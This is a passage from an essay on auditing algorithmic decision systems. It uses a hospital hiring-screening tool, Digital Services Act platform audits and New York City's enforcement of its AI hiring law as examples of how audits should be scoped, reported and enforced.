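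Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan's *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) makes a more general case against systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and base a decision on the result, as some courts do with bail. It argues that these systems tend to fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A good prediction doesn't show which action would help. For example, a court may know that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing without knowing whether a text message would bring him there. What developers can measure often differs from what matters, populations change, and some human outcomes may be hard to predict. People also find it difficult to contest a forecast about themselves. The paper examines eight consequential uses, finds that its objections apply to all of them, and argues that developers should have to prove that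 a system isn't harmful.

An obvious reply to the critics is that recruiters and caseworkers predict too. A recruiter who skims an application for a minute is guessing who will be a good clerk, and her guesses may be worse than the tool's. The critics' argument is strongest where an organisation could avoid prediction. The hospital group could list the qualifications the job requires and draw interviewees at random from everyone who has them. A benefits office could check a random sample of claims, which would also give it a reliable estimate of how much fraud there is. Sepsis alerts are a harder case for the critics, because doctors can examine a flagged patient at once and often learn within hours whether the alert was right.

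In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) offer questions for deciding whether a predictive task is legitimate and an algorithm suitable, and they intend organisations to record their answers. The checklist comparison from the performance audit can add quantitative evidence to those answers. If the checklist identifies 74% of qualified applicants and the screening tool 76%, the auditor's sample is probably too small to establish that the tool is better. The checklist also has the advantage that applicants can understand it.

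### Can an auditor judge suitability?

Many people doubt that an auditor can examine suitability. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam council member, said the questions behind Smart Check are where politics or ethics comes in, and "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox." Whether it is acceptable to investigate six honest claimants for each fraudulent one depends on how much one values privacy, public money and the trust of people on benefits. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. Auditors are not elected, and an organisation that disliked the result could reasonably object that it had been judged by the auditor's political views.

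An auditor can establish, largely as a matter of fact, whether the responsible body made the judgement and justified it. The auditor finds out who chose the cut-off, whether they had the authority, whether they knew how many people each error would affect, and how they answered objections. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a demanding version of this test. An adviser's justification must convince the people it is offered to, and the adviser must actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. An auditor can check the second condition by listing the objections and looking for the answers.

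Amsterdam would do well on some of this and badly on the rest. The city sought out critics and changed the model in response to their criticism. But when the Participation Council objected to the whole project, the city responded mainly by removing variables, and elected council members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The weakness of this approach is that a thoroughly documented bad decision can pass. A benefits office might record that it had considered the 98 honest households and decided that their lost income was a price worth paying. Legal minimums, such as a ban on discrimination and a right to appeal, have to exclude the worst of these decisions. The auditor can also reject a justification that rests on a false claim, for example that a model is more accurate than staff when nobody has compared them. A drafter could write:

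Before the system goes into use, the deployer's governing body must record why it chose this system and cut-off, how many people it expects each type of error to affect, which alternatives it considered, and how it answers objections from the people affected. It must review this record every year. The auditor must reach a negative conclusion if the record is missing, relies on a fact that the evidence contradicts, or leaves a serious objection unanswered. The auditor does not decide whether the governing body struck the right balance.

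Deciding what counts as "serious" still requires judgement, but much less than deciding what a welfare office owes an honest claimant. Under this clause, the hospital group's board would have to explain why it accepts rejecting about 900 qualified applicants a year to save a recruiter 300 hours of reading (6,000 applications at three minutes each).

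## Reporting the result and enforcing the duty

The auditor of the screening tool might write a careful 80-page report, but the hospital group might publish only the sentence "An independent auditor has approved our software" on its careers page. A rejected applicant can't learn from that sentence what the auditor examined, or how thoroughly. An audit law therefore has to specify what the auditor reports and what the audited organization publishes, and a regulator has to check that both comply.

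### What a reader needs

| Item | What the report on the screening tool should state | What a reader might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version, settings, cut-off, jobs, places and dates | The developer replaced the model a month later |
| Criteria | Each requirement, its threshold and who wrote it | The developer chose its own pass mark |
| Auditor's ties | Who appointed and paid the auditor, the fee, and any declared interests | The auditor sells the developer other services |
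| Access | Everything the auditor requested and didn't get | Nobody outside the developer has seen the training data |
| Tests | Methods, sample sizes, and any change of plan after work began | The auditor dropped a test that was going badly |
| Findings by layer | Separate results for data, performance, context and control | Error rates are low, but nobody opens the low-scoring folder |
| Materiality and assurance | How large a fault would change the conclusion, and whether assurance is reasonable or limited | "We found no problems" followed two days of work |
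| Limits | Groups too small to judge, and questions nobody examined | The auditor never considered disability |
| Expiry | An end date, and the events that require a new audit sooner | The audited version is no longer in use |

The European Commission's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act include a report template that requires the name of each member of the audit team and the work that person did, a declaration of interests, test results, and the contributions of any outside experts. The auditor must also describe every change to the planned methods. The 86-page audit report published by X (2025) separates the auditor's report from the company's own statement, so readers can tell which claims the auditor vouches for and which the company does. An appendix gives the nature, timing and results of each test.

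Long reports can still be hard to use. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that the first round of audits under the Act produced hundreds of pages, much of it repetitive. A hiring law should require a one-page summary with the same headings in the same order for every tool, so that an applicant can find the cut-off and a researcher can compare 200 reports.

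An expiry date alone is not enough, because an update can make a conclusion wrong within days. Brundage and colleagues want findings to include the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one fails. For the screening tool, the triggers could be a new model, a different cut-off, use for another job, a marked change in who applies, or a complaint that exposes a fault the audit missed. Some triggers require only a partial audit. If the hospital group raises the cut-off to 70, the auditor has to repeat the work on performance and context, but not the work on the origin of the training data, which hasn't changed.

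Brundage and colleagues also recommend giving the audited company a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without letting it influence the conclusions. The auditor should list every change made at the company's request. The regulator should get the full report. The public version can leave out personal data and code, but its conclusions should be the same.

### A conclusion for the screening tool

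Suppose the hospital group commissioned the audit, and the criteria cover three layers. The auditor's conclusion might read:

> We audited version 4.2 of the screening tool, with a cut-off of 60, as the hospital group used it on 10,000 applications for ward clerk jobs between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026. The hospital group appointed and paid us. We give reasonable assurance on performance and contextual suitability. The tool's performance meets the criteria. It rejected an estimated 24% of qualified applicants (95% confidence interval: 19% to 29%), and the criteria allow up to 30%. In separate samples from each group, the largest difference between groups was 4 percentage points, and the criteria allow up to 10. The tool's contextual suitability does not meet the criteria, which require a recruiter to read every application before the hospital group rejects it. Recruiters opened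 only 1,500 of the 6,000 applications that scored below 60, and the hospital group rejected the other 4,500 unread. We reach no conclusion on the data because the developer refused to show us its 40,000 training applications or the contracts under which it obtained them. We do not know whether it obtained them lawfully or whether their labels are fair. The system as a whole does not meet the criteria. These conclusions lapse on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the hospital group changes the cut-off or the jobs for which it uses the tool.

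The system fails the audit overall because one layer fails, and a good error rate can't make up for 4,500 unread applications. The hospital group can fix this failure without the developer's help.

The developer could truthfully advertise that independent auditors found its tool accurate enough. A law can prevent this by requiring anyone who publicly cites an audit to show its conclusions on every layer in the same place.

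### Three conclusions and the risk of a wrong one

Under the Digital Services Act, the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each legal duty. The conclusion is positive if the platform complied and negative if it did not. It is "positive with comments" if the platform complied but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. The auditor then combines these into an overall opinion, which must be negative if any of them is negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance gives no conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion.

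The amount of work an auditor does to support a conclusion depends on the materiality threshold and on audit risk, the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. The Commission's rules divide audit risk into inherent risk (how likely a breach is, given the system and its use), control risk (how likely the auditee's own checks are to miss a misstatement) and detection risk (how likely the auditor is to miss it too). Accountants often multiply the three, though the rules contain no formula.

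Suppose the auditor of the screening tool treats the review of rejected applications as materially deficient if recruiters skip at least 2% of them. She puts the inherent risk at 50%, based on her experience with busy employers. The hospital group checks its own logs every month, and she thinks those checks would miss the problem 40% of the time. The chance of an uncorrected fault is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. To keep the audit risk at 5%, she can accept a detection risk of 25%. A random sample of 69 rejections is large enough, because if recruiters skip 2% of reviews, the chance that the sample includes none of the skipped ones is 0.98⁶⁹, or just under 25%. If the hospital group had no monthly checks, the detection risk could be no more than 10%, and she would need to sample 114 rejections.

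The 50% and 40% are judgements, and an auditor who wants less work can choose low figures. Publishing the risk analysis, as the Commission's template calls for, at least lets a regulator compare these estimates with what is discovered later.

### What the platform audits have concluded

The first audits under the Act, published in late 2024, covered 19 platforms and search engines. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The second cycle, a year later, covered 23 services. Nineteen received negative opinions, the adult site Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. KPMG reports separately on the other two, Facebook and Instagram.

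These figures make compliance look dreadful, but the conclusions on individual duties look much better:

| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shares come from an analysis by KPMG (2026), which has audited TikTok. The two sets of figures are compatible because a single failure makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would avoid a negative opinion only about 5% of the time. When nearly every platform gets a negative overall opinion, the opinion gives them little reason to improve, and readers can learn almost nothing from it about which platform is worst. The Act was still right to require a conclusion on each duty, and the list of failed duties is more informative than the overall opinion. The fall from 11% to 6% may reflect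 better compliance, but the group of platforms also changed, and auditors and platforms had a year to agree on benchmarks.

The results were more favourable to the platforms on the Act's broadest duties, Articles 34 and 35, which require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to fundamental rights. In the first cycle, most conclusions on these articles were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors gave four disclaimers of opinion, all to companies the Commission was investigating over these same duties, so the audits were least informative where the regulator already had doubts. The DSA Observatory objects that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a safeguard; a platform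 can do both without reducing the risk.

Critics also point to who did the audits. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first cycle, while KPMG, Deloitte and FTI Consulting audited one each. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms. The results don't show whether large firms were more lenient. X, the only platform with negative conclusions on systemic risk, had hired the smaller FTI, but Wikipedia, the only service with no negative conclusions at all, had also hired a smaller firm, Holistic AI. Two cases are too few to tell whether a negative conclusion reflects a strict auditor or a bad platform. A regulator could find out by having a second firm repeat part of an audit.

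Publication has at least made outside scrutiny possible. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), for example, compares the public versions of the reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, from which the companies had removed confidential material.

### Assurance about a whole company

Reasonable and limited assurance describe how likely the auditor's conclusion is to be wrong. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers instead describe how much the auditor had to rely on the company's own claims.

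The auditor takes many of the developer's claims on trust at AAL-1 and checks more of them against internal evidence at AAL-2. The paper proposes AAL-1, the best existing practice, as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are meant to expose deliberate deception, are goals for later research.

An audit report should state separately how sure the auditor is that a company's figures are consistent and how sure the auditor is that they are genuine. An auditor can be very sure that the figures are consistent but have no way of knowing whether staff invented them.

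Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a frontier model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. Thieves could steal it, staff could rely on it for work that nobody monitors, or managers could overrule the people responsible for safety. The audits they propose therefore cover computing hardware and governance as well as software. They call it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about the whole from an isolated test of one part.

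The opposite mistake, accepting a company-level report in place of an audit that closely examines one use of a decision system, matters more to the hospital group. If the screening tool runs on another company's language model, that company might hold an excellent AAL-2 report on its security and management. But the auditors would have had no reason to look at ward clerks, foreign certificates or a cut-off of 60, so the report would give the hospital group no evidence about how the tool treats its own applicants.

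### Two complaints in two years

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's hiring law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and posing as complainants. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

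Misrouting can't fully explain why so few complaints arrived. Even if three quarters of genuine complaints had also been misrouted, the two that arrived would imply only about eight attempts in a city of more than eight million people. Most rejected applicants probably don't know that software scored them, let alone that the employer needed an audit.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that were known to have published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools under the law and so has an interest in how strictly the city reviews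 audit reports. Nobody has ruled on the potential violations. Still, the comparison probably understates what the city was missing, because all 32 companies had published audits and most employers had not.

The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help, but it used neither when it decided whether companies had complied.

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) had identified problems earlier through interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and developers, and the people involved disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The paper concludes that the law rested on the mistaken theory that publishing results would by itself stop employers from using biased tools. Sixteen interviews can't measure how common these problems were, but they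 explain how an employer could publish an audit that the state later found inadequate.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, expert help and annual checks that audits are up to date. It would not research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because the department relies on complaints and received two, so it has very little evidence about compliance.

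The department's capacity has grown since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The same staff also have to cover pricing and subscriptions. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said stricter enforcement would follow if the department carried out the recommendations. A bill introduced in May would create an AI office inside the department with an online complaints portal.

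The city has similar trouble supervising its own software. In August the Comptroller reported that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 advice on how its agencies govern AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools, no consistent standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June. By late August the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing more about the office's work.

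### Six remedies

| Remedy | What it would have changed in New York | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Shows which employers have an audit, an exemption or neither | Catch employers that never register |
| Standard format | Makes missing figures and copied results easy to spot | Show whether the figures are true |
| Inspection of auditors' work | Finds the faults that the department overlooked | Reach tools that nobody has audited |
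| Penalties | Makes it expensive to ignore the law | Deter anyone who expects to escape notice |
| Duty to correct | Stops an employer from publishing a bad result and carrying on | Work when the audit missed the fault |
| Access for affected people | Gives rejected applicants a reason and a way to complain | Reveal patterns that no single applicant can see |

A register is cheap, and the other remedies depend on it. It should list signed claims of exemption as well as audits, so that outsiders can tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The city's incomplete inventory shows the risk of relying on self-reporting, so the regulator should also collect customer lists from the developers of hiring tools and check them for employers missing from the register.

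Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to inspect those who audit frontier AI. It would resemble the board that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A city could start inspections without a new institution if two state employees with a checklist reread one in ten published hiring audits and asked the auditors for the underlying data.

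New York's penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but how well they deter employers also depends on how often the city catches offenders. Suppose an audit costs $60,000, and the city fines an employer without one $1,500 a day for 60 days, or $90,000 in total. If it catches one such employer in 50, the expected fine is $1,800. An employer that cared only about money would skip the audit unless the city caught at least two offenders in three. With fines ten times as high, the city would still have to catch one in 15. Raising the chance of detection would probably deter more employers than raising the fine, and courts are less likely to object to it.

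New York's law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit finds deficiencies must correct them, describe what it did in an audit implementation report, and undergo another evaluation, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains. A platform may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. For hiring tools, a drafter could set a firmer rule:

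Within 60 days of a negative conclusion, the deployer must correct the fault and have the auditor test the correction, or stop using the score to reject applicants. It must also offer a new human review to everyone whose application the fault may have affected in the audit period.

Without the last sentence, the audit would help only next year's applicants, not the 4,500 people whose applications nobody opened. Legislators tend to narrow such rights. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Earlier versions would also have required employers to state the main reasons for a rejection, but the final version does not.

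### The case against heavier duties

Audits are expensive for small employers. A $60,000 audit costs the hospital group $6 per application for its 10,000 applications, but it would cost a clinic with 100 applications $600 per application. To reduce this cost, the developer could commission one audit of the data and the model for all its customers, and each employer would pay only for a check of its own cut-off, applicants and staff. A clinic whose manager reads every application could skip that check too.

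There are also too few good auditors. A handful of firms did the platform audits, and the first cycle covered only 19 services. If a law covered thousands of employers at once, many would buy the cheapest audit available, as factories did in Gujarat. Legislators can start with the largest employers and extend the duty as the number of competent auditors grows. Applicants to smaller employers would be unprotected for some years, but false assurances from poor audits would not protect them either.

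The objection that employers will respond to disclosure by testing less is harder to answer. By September 2024, New York's law had led some employers to avoid hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Dropping a biased tool serves the law's purpose, but an employer that goes back to having a recruiter skim each application for a minute may be no fairer, and nobody will measure the recruiter's decisions. The law could remove the incentive to avoid tools by making large employers publish pass rates for each group whichever hiring method they use.

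Other employers test in secret. DLA Piper suggests that companies consider having lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their existing audits, which opponents in court generally can't obtain. The advice is sensible, and it shows how fear of lawsuits can keep useful findings from the public. Connecticut partly addresses this by letting courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. Legislators could go further and protect voluntary tests from use in court if the employer promptly corrects any fault found, while still requiring publication of the official audit.

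Some opponents of the audit duty would drop it and rely on discrimination law. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. The threat of a lawsuit puts little burden on careful employers, but a rejected applicant must suspect the software and then find evidence against it. A good audit provides that evidence, but a bad one that no regulator reads gives the employer a defence. A city that can't afford to inspect a sample of the audits it requires would therefore do better to require fewer of them.
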